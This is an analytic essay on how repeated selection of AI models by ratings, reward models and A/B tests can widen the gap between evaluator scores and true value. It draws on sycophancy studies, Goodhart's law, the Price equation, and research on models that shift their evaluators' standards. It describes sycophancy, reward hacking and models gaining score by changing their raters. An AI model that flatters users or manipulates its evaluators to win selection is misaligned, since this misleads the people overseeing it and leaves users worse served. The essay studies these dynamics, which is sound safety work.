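# How repeated selection can widen the gap between what AI evaluators reward and what is good, without any model intending it

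## What is the proxy gap, and how could selection widen it?

AI developers usually make many versions of a model, score them, keep the ones that score well and build the next versions from those. The scores come from people, or from software that predicts what people would think, and neither is a perfect judge of quality.

Suppose a developer has two versions of a writing assistant, and people who use either one end up with equally good emails. One version opens its feedback with a little praise, which leaves users slightly more impressed, so it gets a higher average rating. The developer keeps that version and builds next year's assistant from it, though neither version planned to get itself kept. If each year's candidates differ in the same way and the developer keeps choosing the higher-rated one, the ratings will rise over a few years without the emails getting any better.

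Naveed and Fain (2026) tested something close to this pair in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two sycophantic versions of different strength. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version. For satisfaction, they rated it 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and an AI grader found no detectable difference in the final emails, though the results can't rule out a difference from the baseline of about a fifth of a point on a scale of 0 to 5. A developer going by ratings would drop the objective version, even though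 it was the best of the four at sticking to correct answers when a user pushed back. On a test of truthfulness under pressure, its final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the baseline.

These results match the writing-assistant story only partly. Ratings and email quality came from different people doing different tasks. The instructions also changed the assistant's warmth along with its readiness to agree, so users may have given lower ratings because of its manner. Neither version with added sycophancy scored significantly above the baseline, so the advantage of pleasing people may level off early, at least in ratings that follow a short conversation.

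### Score and true value

An evaluator is anyone or anything that scores a model, such as a paid rater, a user, a program, or a developer deciding on a release. True value is how good the model is by the standard the evaluator should apply, which for the writing assistant is how much it improves people's emails. The proxy gap is the score minus the true value. If both assistants have a true value of 70 out of 100 and users give them 70 and 74, their proxy gaps are 0 and 4.

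The gap can be negative, as when users give 60 to a blunt assistant that deserves 70. Even a large gap doesn't change which candidate is chosen if it is the same for all of them. An evaluator who adds ten points to every candidate still picks the best one. But when the gap differs between candidates, the evaluator can choose the wrong one.

The subtraction is an idealisation, because a developer who could measure true value would use it and ignore the score. Researchers study the gap indirectly, either with a slower and more expensive measurement or in a simulation where they set both numbers themselves. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a simulation in which each model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how well it does on the test and another for its real effect.

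The praise in the example is a mild case of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. It includes flattery, agreeing with a mistaken opinion, and giving up a right answer because the user objects. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a test in which sycophantic behaviour occurred in 58.2% of medical and mathematical queries. In 14.7%, the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed. Much of the evidence on proxy gaps concerns sycophancy, but length, confidence or neat formatting could also earn a model undeserved credit.

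### Four points of choice

Developers and users choose among models at four points: training updates, checkpoint choice, release decisions and market choice.

Training a single model involves thousands of updates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, something scores them, and an update adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the scores derive from human judgments. People can't read millions of answers, so developers usually collect a smaller set of human comparisons and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. The reward model is a proxy for the raters' judgments, which are already a proxy for true value. Developers combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed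 with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and adds that how heavily each signal counts relative to the others shapes the resulting behaviour.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. A training run produces many checkpoints, and developers often do several runs with different data and compare the results. *X-Intelligence 3.0* (2025) describes a model for the semiconductor display industry whose developers had another AI model grade the candidates against reference answers. The AI grader picked the same top three as human graders, but the human graders' average scores for the seven candidates ranged only from 2.308 to 2.435 on a scale that goes up to 3. When candidates are that close, a small amount of undeserved credit can change which one wins.

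Release decisions often depend on an A/B test, in which the developer gives a new version to some users, leaves others on the old one, and compares how the two groups respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 such a test favoured an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' responses and released the update, found it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after the release.

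Selection also happens in the market, where people and companies adopt some products and not others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, note that buyers choose models from public leaderboards, which rank them by human votes. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model behind them more. But people who rate an answer highly in an experiment may not pay for the product, and buyers also care about price and ability.

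Training updates make up what engineers call the inner loop, the ordinary training of one model. The other three belong to an outer loop, the slower process that chooses among trained models. A developer can fix one loop without changing the other. For example, a company might stop using user ratings in training but still release whichever checkpoint wins the A/B test. The outer loop can also select against traits that the inner loop rewards. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that developers test for unwanted behaviour before they deploy, so a trait that earned reward in training can keep a model from being released.

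### Variation, unequal success and inheritance

Selection here means any process that keeps, copies or spreads some model variants more than others because of their scores. The term is borrowed from biology, where Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (unequal success), and offspring resemble their parents in that success (inheritance). Lewontin stressed that the conditions can hold for any entities, and that inheritance can be genetic or cultural. The conditions don't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use will change in proportion if one divides faster.

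AI models meet the conditions fairly easily. Versions differ because developers vary the data and settings, and because training is partly random. Success is unequal because developers build on the high scorers and drop the rest. Later models inherit from a chosen model when a developer continues training from its weights, trains a successor on its answers, or reuses its recipe. A lineage is a model and the later models that inherit from it in any of these ways. A round is one cycle of producing variants, scoring them, and building the next models from those chosen. The closest biological parallel is dog or pigeon breeding, since people do the choosing.

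The process can most easily break down at inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* relays an objection from the philosopher Samir Okasha that the parents that leave many offspring may not be the ones whose offspring resemble them, in which case nothing changes from one generation to the next. A praising assistant could win every comparison without passing on its tendency to praise if its developer trained each successor from scratch on data with the praise filtered out.

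Even when all three conditions hold, the proxy gap widens only if there are inherited differences that raise the score more than they raise true value. Such differences are probably common. Under the simplest assumptions in Eicher, where test signal and real effect follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.8 between the two still leaves about one belief in ten that looks good on the test but does harm. Models can still improve while the gap widens. For example, if the score rises by ten points and true value rises by six, the gap grows by four.

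### A fixed evaluator and a shifting one

Discussions of this subject often run together two claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that the gap can widen even when the evaluator stays the same, because the models change. High scores come partly from real quality and partly from undeserved credit, so a developer who keeps the highest scorers will tend to select for both. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In Eicher's simplest simulation, final scores after many rounds of selection were nearly the same, about 0.39 to 0.43, whether the test tracked real value perfectly or not at all. But average true value ended at 0.398 with the perfect test and at about zero with the useless one.

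The other claim is that the models change their evaluator. An evaluator shift is a change in an evaluator's standards or accuracy caused by exposure to model outputs. Users of the praising assistant might come to expect praise, so that a plainer rival seems cold. Or they might get used to fluent answers and stop checking facts, so that errors count against a model less than they used to. Later choices then follow the changed standard and reward the same behavior that changed it.

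*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways a news recommender can improve if its developer judges it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can get better at predicting, or it can change its users until they are easier to predict. The paper adds that human feedback has the same weakness, because altering people's preferences can make those preferences easier to satisfy.

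*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop of this kind mathematically. Earlier work mostly held preferences fixed. Here, users pick their favourites from a model's outputs, the model retrains on those picks, and the users' preferences drift toward what the model now produces. If the model trains only on the picked outputs, an item with a large enough head start eventually takes over both the model's outputs and the users' preferences. The analysis has no measure of true value separate from preferences, so it can show that a model and its evaluators move together but not whether they move away from what is good.

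In principle, scoring an old, unchanged model again can separate the two claims, because its score will move only if the evaluator has changed. Chen and colleagues did roughly this with 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The voters had become harder to please, which lowers scores and, other things equal, shrinks a positive proxy gap.

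Nearly all the models that Chen and colleagues followed declined in this way, and in 2024 the stronger model in a pair still won about as often as before. A shift that changes every model's score equally gives selection no basis for favoring one model over another. When a shift raises scores, the benefit is shared if all models gain equally, and private if the gain goes mainly to the lineage that caused the shift. Only a private benefit gives that lineage an advantage in the next round.

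### Why neither claim needs intent

Here, a model has intent if it represents its effect on its evaluator and acts to produce that effect. The praising assistant needs only a habit of opening with a compliment when someone shares a draft. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training strengthens whatever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour, and such a pattern can be as crude as grabbing trash whenever trash is in view. The developer, not the model, compares the ratings. A model that did plan to please its evaluator would also score well, and its ratings could be identical.

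The benefit of evaluator shift arrives later, once the evaluator has become easier to satisfy. A small test by Krueger and colleagues shows that copying the winners can favour giving up reward now for more later, even among learners that cannot look ahead. In the test, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, "defect" and "cooperate". Defecting earns half a point more in the current step but lowers the reward in the next step by a full point. The inner loop counted only the current step's reward, and the learner's whole policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, so it could not plan. Without an outer loop, these learners almost never settled on cooperating. The researchers then added an outer loop that periodically replaced the weakest fifth of a population with copies of the strongest fifth. In large populations, cooperation often took over. The action in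 this test changed a later reward rather than a person's judgment, so the result is little evidence of how easily real evaluators shift.

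## What does choosing by score select for when the evaluator does not change?

Suppose the evaluator keeps the same standards in every round. A model's score is S = V + E, where V is the model's true value and E is the evaluator's error, or the model's proxy gap. The developer sees only S. Whether choosing by S widens the average gap depends on how V and E vary among the candidates and how much of E the next models inherit.

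### The Price equation

Evolutionary biologists have an equation for this kind of accounting, which George Price published in the early 1970s. He meant it to cover selection in general and not only genes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it for any two groups where members of the later group descend from members of the earlier one, which fits models and their successors. For evaluator error, the equation is:

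change in mean E = Cov(w, E) / w̄ + mean(w × ΔE) / w̄

Here w is the number of successors a model gets, w̄ is the average of w over all models, and ΔE is the successors' average error minus the error of the model they came from. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high when the other is low.

The covariance part is the selection term, which is positive when models with more undeserved credit get more successors. The other part is the transmission term, the average change in error from a model to its successors, weighted toward models with many successors. Frank stresses that this term covers everything other than selection. For AI models, that could include new training data, chance differences between training runs, retraining on curated outputs, or a deliberate attempt to train the error away.

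The two writing assistants from the earlier example had gaps of 0 and 4, so their mean gap was 2. If the developer builds only on the praising one, the selection term is +2. If its successors inherit the praise in full, the transmission term is zero and the mean gap doubles to 4. If the developer instead filters most of the praise out of the training data and the successors have a gap of 1, the transmission term is −3 and the mean gap falls from 2 to 1, even though selection favoured praise.

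The equation is true by definition, and some biologists criticize it for that. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who call it the equivalent of a tautology and warn that it can fool people into thinking they have built a model of something. Frank accepts the word "tautology" but replies that the equation is useful because it separates selection from everything else. The critics' point still holds here, because the equation can't show that the gap will widen without facts about which models succeed and what their successors inherit. Frank also notes that the equation lacks the information needed to follow a population through many rounds, so anyone who does that has to assume something about what the new variants look like.

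A developer who chooses by score can respond only to the total score, S = V + E, and not to E separately. If the number of successors rises linearly with the score, the selection term is proportional to the covariance of S and E, which equals Var(E) + Cov(V, E), where Var(E) is the variance of E. So if error is uncorrelated with value, any variation in error makes the selection term positive.

### The best of ten candidates

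Suppose a developer has ten candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Value and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is their sum, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average about 2.18 above the mean score. Because value and error have the same variance, each accounts for half of that lead on average, or about 1.09.

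If the next models fully inherit the winner's value and gap, and the developer makes ten new variants that differ from the winner by the same amounts, the next round adds another 1.09 to both value and the gap. After five rounds, the score has risen by about 10.9, value by 5.4 and the gap by 5.4. The models have improved, but the developer sees twice the actual improvement.

The number ten isn't special. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the corresponding multiples as 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen, which would make the winner's lead about 1.46 or 2.50. The split stays half and half, so choosing from more candidates brings more of both. (One pick from ten also carries at most 3.3 bits of information.)

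The split depends on how widely error varies and how it relates to value. The table uses ten candidates and a standard deviation of 1 for value throughout.

| Evaluator error | Gain in score | Gain in value | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 1, independent of value | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Standard deviation 2, independent of value | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Standard deviation 2, correlation −0.75 with value | 2.18 | −0.54 | 2.72 |

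### When value falls

In the last row, choosing the highest score makes the models worse. The developer would still see the score rise by 2.18, the same as in the first row, where the models get better.

With a correlation of −0.75, the covariance of value and error is −0.75 × 1 × 2 = −1.5. The variance of the score is 1 + 4 − 3 = 2, the same as before. Value's share of any gain in score is its covariance with the score divided by the score's variance, which is (1 − 1.5) / 2 = −0.25. Error's share is (4 − 1.5) / 2 = 1.25. So the winner tends to be a candidate with slightly below-average value and a large error in its favour.

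For normal distributions, value falls exactly when Cov(V, E) is below −Var(V). Since no correlation can go below −1, this can only happen if error varies more than value. How much more depends on the correlation. At −0.75, the standard deviation of error has to be more than 1.33 times that of value, and at −0.3, more than 3.3 times.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive the same share in a different way. They consider every candidate that scores above a cut-off, then raise the cut-off without limit. The average value of those candidates approaches the cut-off multiplied by (Var(V) + Cov(V, E)) / (Var(V) + Var(E) + 2Cov(V, E)). They state the result for cases where value varies more than error, which makes the fraction positive, so stricter selection keeps raising average value. But the correlation between score and value among the candidates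 above the cut-off shrinks toward zero, so a score that sorts a wide field well can be almost useless for ranking the candidates that remain.

It isn't clear how often real evaluators meet the condition for value to fall. There is some reason to expect a negative correlation, because pleasing someone can conflict with correcting them. In Naveed and Fain's experiments, the version that best held on to correct answers also got lower satisfaction ratings. But neat formatting may earn undeserved credit without reducing accuracy, in which case the covariance is about zero and value still rises. If the correlation is negative but too weak to meet the condition, value also rises, but more slowly than the score.

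These results assume that extreme errors are very rare, as they are in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed distribution, huge errors are uncommon but still likely enough to matter. Suppose one candidate in a thousand uses a trick that earns it 50 undeserved points. A group of ten candidates will include one of these about 1% of the time, while a group of 10,000 almost always will. When such a candidate is present, it will win regardless of its actual value.

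*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the cut-off far enough brings the average value of the selected candidates back to that of an ordinary candidate. If error is independent and light-tailed, their average value keeps rising with the cut-off. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the score can become negatively correlated with the goal.

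Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores two open reward models gave to large samples of text. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring. But the researchers think the errors of real reward models probably depend on how good the text is, and the result can then fail even when tails are light. One of their examples amounts to an evaluator that scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but is erratic about middling ones, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to middling answers.

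### Eicher's simulation

The best-of-ten example covers one round and assumes that later rounds look the same, while Eicher's simulation runs for 100 rounds. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, an earlier write-up of the project, describes 300 models, each holding 50 "beliefs" (pairs of a test signal and a true value) from a pool of 3,000. Each test question activates a random tenth of the beliefs, and a model's score is roughly the average test signal of the beliefs that the questions activate. Models with higher scores are more likely to leave copies in the next generation, and a selection-strength setting controls how much more likely. Eicher ran each setting 50 times.

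The version most relevant to the proxy gap has three clusters of beliefs. Benign beliefs average 0.7 in both test score and true value. Neutral beliefs average 0.2 on the test and 0.1 in value. Deceptive beliefs average 0.7 on the test but −0.7 in value, so the test does not distinguish them from benign ones. The final share of deceptive beliefs averaged about 32% when they made up 10% of the beliefs at the start, and 55% when they made up half.

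The 10% and 32% figures measure different things, so the share did not triple. The 10% is the size of one cluster, while the 32% is the share of all beliefs that have a positive test signal and a negative value, including many neutral beliefs. Given the spread of each cluster in the earlier write-up, about 27% to 30% of the pool already fits that description before any selection, depending on how the other two clusters divide the remaining 90%. Measured the same way at both ends, the share rises by only a few percentage points, and the final share varied between runs with a standard deviation of about six points.

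Selection strength made little difference to the outcome. When Eicher raised it from 1 to 15, the final average value stayed between −0.048 and −0.080. One likely reason is that successors in these runs were exact copies. Selection could therefore act only on the 300 initial bundles of beliefs, and soon there were no differences left to select on.

Eicher then let the copying process occasionally swap a belief for a random one from the pool, which gave selection a steady supply of new variants. At the strongest setting, the score ended at 0.962, compared with 0.698 for exact copying. True value was slightly lower under the strongest selection (−0.083) than under the weakest (−0.058). With the cluster sizes in the earlier write-up, the pool averages 0.55 on the test and −0.04 in value. A hundred rounds of strong selection therefore added about 0.4 to the score and nothing to value, so the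 whole gain was proxy gap. This seems to illustrate the argument better than the rise in deceptive beliefs does.

Better tests helped, though not one at a time. Eicher compared several changes with a baseline, using 53 runs of each:

- Adding questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered average value by 0.060.
- Gradually raising the correlation between test signal and true value cut the deceptive share by 0.044, but it also lowered scores by 0.101, and the gain in value of 0.048 was too small to be sure of.
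- Doing both, together with random swaps, raised value by 0.122 and cut the deceptive share by 0.087, while scores stayed about the same.

Eicher didn't test the ingredients in pairs, so it's hard to know which of them mattered in the combination. Eicher also assumed the better evaluator in the simulation. A developer would have to find a way to make a test track true value more closely, and the simulation doesn't show how.

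The "beliefs" in the simulation are abstract numbers. Eicher did not measure them in any language model, and chose the sizes and averages of the clusters. The simulation shows what repeated selection would do if a test can't separate good traits from harmful ones, but it is not evidence of how common such traits are.

### Is this only measurement error?

A statistician may recognize much of this as the winner's curse. When someone picks the highest of several noisy measurements, that measurement is probably too high, and the excess goes away when the winner is measured again. On this view, selection only produces an inflated score, which a careful developer wouldn't have believed, and no gap grows in the models themselves.

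A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, and *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that picking the model with the top score rewards luck in the sample as well as ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena. If a company privately tests many variants there and publishes only the best performer, the published rating will be too high on average, and the company can overtake a rival whose models are better.

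Hu and Tang measured how large this effect can get when selection repeats. They had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small set of questions. When that set had 16 questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on it than on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

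Luck of this kind doesn't build up from round to round if the test questions are new each time, because successors don't inherit it. Frank includes this in the Price equation by dividing a trait into a part that parents transmit and a part they don't. Only the covariance between success and the transmitted part carries over. Breeders use a simplified form in which the response to selection equals the parents' advantage multiplied by heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. In the best-of-ten example, suppose half of the variance in error comes from luck and half from an inherited habit of praising the user. The winner's error is still about 1.09, but only about 0.54 carries over to the next round.

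Reusing the same test makes the distinction less clear. An instruction that happens to suit 16 particular questions will keep suiting them, and its rewrites may suit them too. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions, the excess grew over the first few rounds and then levelled off, averaging 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20. Hu and Tang suggest that a lucky instruction is hard for later ones to beat, which slows further change, though they didn't isolate this mechanism.

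Testing the winner a second time doesn't reveal the error when the evaluator consistently over-rewards a habit. If users give too much credit for praise, new users looking at new emails will do so too, and the winner's score will be confirmed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case, in which an analyst uses a statistical model of the wrong form to choose among treatments and picks one that has no benefit. Choosing with one half of the data and checking with the other doesn't help, because the error lies in the form of the model.

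More judges help only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula in which J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With an average correlation of 0.5, ten judges are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones.

Experiments with reward models fit this fairly well. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models to imitate a larger one that stood in for true quality. They picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. With a single reward model, choosing from more answers could eventually lower true quality. When they scored each answer by the lowest of the five rewards, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement, they saw no such decline. But the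 mistakes in their training labels were random, so the labels contained no consistent human bias for all five to learn. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) also found that groups of reward models were more robust than single ones, but that a language model could still exploit errors they all shared.

A developer also can't find a shared error by studying the judges' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a simple substitution. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that is better by that amount and rated correctly. The judges also disagree to the same extent in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs a measure of quality from outside the panel.

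Statistical correction has a similar limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "regressional Goodhart" for the case where score and goal are imperfectly correlated. It describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because a Bayesian can discount high scores in advance. In the best-of-ten example, the discount halves every score, which gives the developer an accurate estimate of the winner's value, 1.09 on average. But halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the same candidate wins and its successors inherit the same undeserved credit.

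An independent measure slows the gap's growth if the developer uses it to choose among candidates. If the developer uses it only after choosing, it reveals an inherited gap but leaves it in the model. Suppose the developer in the best-of-ten example ranks candidates by the average of two measures, each with an error of variance 1, and the errors are independent of each other and of value. The winner's gain in value rises from 1.09 to 1.26, and its gain in error on the original measure falls from 1.09 to 0.63. Independence is hard to achieve, and Afrin and Shihab think it is most credible when the measures work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers exactly and a separate AI judge, and least credible when both are closely related language models.

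## When does selection reward a model for changing its evaluator?

Now suppose the evaluator does change. After using assistant A for a few months, people become more lenient and give 3.8 out of 5 to an assistant they would once have rated 3.5. Whether this helps A in the developer's next comparison depends on how the ratings of its rival, B, change.

### Four conditions

If A makes the raters 0.3 more lenient toward every assistant, A's and B's ratings both rise by 0.3, so A gains no advantage over B. If the raters instead become 0.3 more lenient toward A and only 0.1 toward B, perhaps because they have got used to A's manner, A gains 0.2 on B.

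The habit that made the raters more lenient may also lower A's early rating. Suppose A ends every chat by asking users what they have achieved. This makes them fonder of A over the months, but it irritates them at first and takes 0.25 off A's early rating. If the two assistants are otherwise equal, a developer who adds the early and later ratings together will find A 0.05 behind. In general, A's advantage is a − b − c, where a is how much the shift raises A's later rating, b is how much it raises B's, and c is how much the habit lowers A's early rating.

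Selection therefore rewards A for the shift only under four conditions:

- The shift happens before a score that counts. If the developer chooses before the raters have softened, their leniency comes too late.
- The benefit returns to the lineage that caused it, so that a is larger than b.
- The benefit exceeds any cost in current score, so that a − b is larger than c.
- A's successors inherit the habit. Otherwise A wins, but the next assistants don't soften anyone.

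Whether selection favours A can depend on how the developer adds up the scores. If the leniency lasts for two later rounds, A loses 0.25 once and gains 0.4 in total, which leaves it 0.15 ahead. If the developer drops the loser after the early rating, A never reaches the round in which it would have benefited. A developer who looks only at the latest rating ignores the early loss. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* describes a case like this, in which a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft and the developer keeps whichever does best in the final game. If an agent could improve its final game by doing worse in the early ones, this selection would favour doing so.

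The timing condition can also hold within ordinary training. Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that developers call an episode, such as one chat with a user, from the period over which consequences affect the training updates (*Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his 2023 report on AI deception, *Scheming AIs*). Suppose users rate a chat at the end and training credits the whole chat with that rating. Flattery in the first message can then lead the user to give a higher rating, and the inner loop can reinforce the flattery. Reinforcing an effect that takes months to develop will usually require an outer loop, but *Scheming AIs* cautions that developers can't assume they know which period their training rewards.

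Unlike the tiresome question, praise may raise the current rating. If it does, c is negative, and praise can spread even if its effect on the raters helps every assistant equally. Selection then favours praise for its immediate effect, and the change in the raters is a by-product. An evaluator could change a lot this way without the change itself giving any lineage an advantage.

A shared shift also matters when models only have to pass a fixed bar. Suppose a company releases any assistant that averages at least 4.0, and A and B average 3.8 and 3.7. If the raters become 0.3 more lenient toward both, the averages rise to 4.1 and 4.0, and both assistants pass, although neither has improved. A's lead over B is still 0.1, but each proxy gap has grown by 0.3, and the company now releases assistants that it would have rejected before.

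### Where the benefit goes

Whether a benefit is private depends partly on how the developer compares the assistants. If one panel rates both, raters whom A has made more lenient can also rate B more leniently. In an A/B test, each user sees and rates only one version, so only A benefits from the leniency it produces.

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) describe a similar problem with training data. When two algorithms in a test learn from the same pool of user data, each one's results depend partly on data the other generated. They call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". In one test on a recommender with millions of users, a new algorithm promoted recently published content in a quarter of the test. Users in countries still on the old algorithm also engaged more with recent content if their country's viewing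 overlapped with that of countries on the new one. In the countries on the new algorithm, overlap made almost no difference. The old algorithm therefore seems to have benefited from the new one's data, with little benefit in the other direction, though the researchers caution that comparing behaviour before and during the test isn't fully rigorous evidence.

This kind of sharing can make a developer choose the worse algorithm. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves this for algorithms that repeatedly choose among options with unknown payoffs. A greedy algorithm always picks the option that has performed best so far. On its own, it can get stuck on a poor option, and its expected losses relative to always choosing the best option grow in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying other options, it learns from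 those trials without taking the losses from the bad ones. Its expected losses then stay below a fixed amount, while the other algorithm's keep growing slowly. The A/B test therefore favours the greedy algorithm, although giving it to everyone would be much worse than giving everyone the other one.

Sharing data doesn't reverse the result when the worse algorithm's fault is that it experiments too much. To check for a reversal, Li and colleagues suggest moving more and more users to the apparent winner and seeing whether overall results get worse. If they do, the winner was probably relying on the loser's data.

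The same arithmetic puts a model at a disadvantage if it gives up some of its own score to soften raters it shares with a rival. Brennan and colleagues tested a design in which each algorithm learns only from its own users' data, which reduces the free riding but leaves each algorithm with less data. Separating raters in the same way would make the comparison between models fairer, but it would also remove the protection that shared raters provide, because each model would keep the full benefit of any leniency it caused.

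The amount a firm can gain by changing its users is also limited. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) defines a firm's performative power as the average amount by which its most influential available action would change its users' data. The paper compares a firm that fits its predictions to past data with one that also accounts for how its predictions change people. The second firm's prediction error can be at most 4LP lower, where P is performative power and L is how sharply the error responds to a change in the data. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the limiting case, in which a firm with no such power can only optimise for existing conditions.

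In the model of Hardt and colleagues, personalisation raises performative power and competition lowers it. If users are spread evenly among ten firms, a change by one firm reaches only a tenth of them. Competition between just two firms offering perfect substitutes can reduce each firm's power to zero, but firms that collude regain the power of a monopoly. These results are about prediction in simplified markets, so they may not hold for ratings of AI assistants. Competition also limits only what one firm can gain by acting alone. If every firm's assistant praises its users for some other reason, the users may still change.

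Hardt and colleagues list A/B testing among the ways a firm can choose a model by its effects after deployment. This matters for the timing condition because a developer who releases whichever version wins a long test is selecting on any change in the users during the test, even if nobody at the company had that change in mind.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues presented an early version of the founding experiments on whether selection finds such benefits in a 2019 workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for any change in an algorithm's input data that its own behaviour causes. Evaluator shift is one example. These shifts can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so reduces crashes in its data. A news recommender could change who uses the service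 or what the same users like to read.

An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. Krueger and colleagues call it hidden if the learner acts as though it weren't there, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. In the news recommender, for example, driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict would raise the score. An algorithm that learns only from the error in its current prediction gets no signal that driving them away would help. But a developer who runs several recommenders for a month and keeps the most accurate may pick one that drove those readers away.

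The researchers built two "unit tests" to find out which training methods reveal incentives like this. Each is an environment so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals.

In one test, a learner guesses two numbers at every step. Both are drawn from distributions with a mean of zero, so the best guess for each is zero. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous guess for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero. The score is squared error, so guessing just above 0.5 for the second number adds about 0.25 to the expected error at that step and removes σ² from the expected error at the next. If σ² is more than 0.25, the worse guess lowers the total expected error.

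The other test is the choice between defecting and cooperating described earlier. It adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

A learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 1/2 now and raises the same learner's reward by 1 later. A short-sighted learner should therefore defect. Krueger and colleagues count a learner as failing the test if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation here stands for changing the environment to get a better score later.

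### What the outer loop added

The outer loop mentioned earlier used population-based training, which replaced the weights of the weakest fifth of the learners with copies of the strongest fifth's, then slightly changed settings such as the learning rate. It had the same effect on the prediction test as on the prisoner's dilemma. Learners almost always passed without it, but in large populations they often failed once the researchers added it.

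The prisoner's-dilemma experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and large populations with short intervals between comparisons produced the most cooperation. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. The inner loop pushes every learner toward defection between comparisons, so a shorter interval gives it less time to undo the effect of the copying.

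Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The simpler one is that an outer loop can score results over a longer period than the inner loop. To test this alone, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to raise its total reward over the whole interval. As expected, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

That can't be the full explanation, because population-based training produced cooperation even with an interval of one step. The other proposed mechanism is a correlation between a learner's present policy and its past behaviour. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so it's probably receiving the reward for that. An outer loop that selects only on the latest reward will then tend to copy cooperators.

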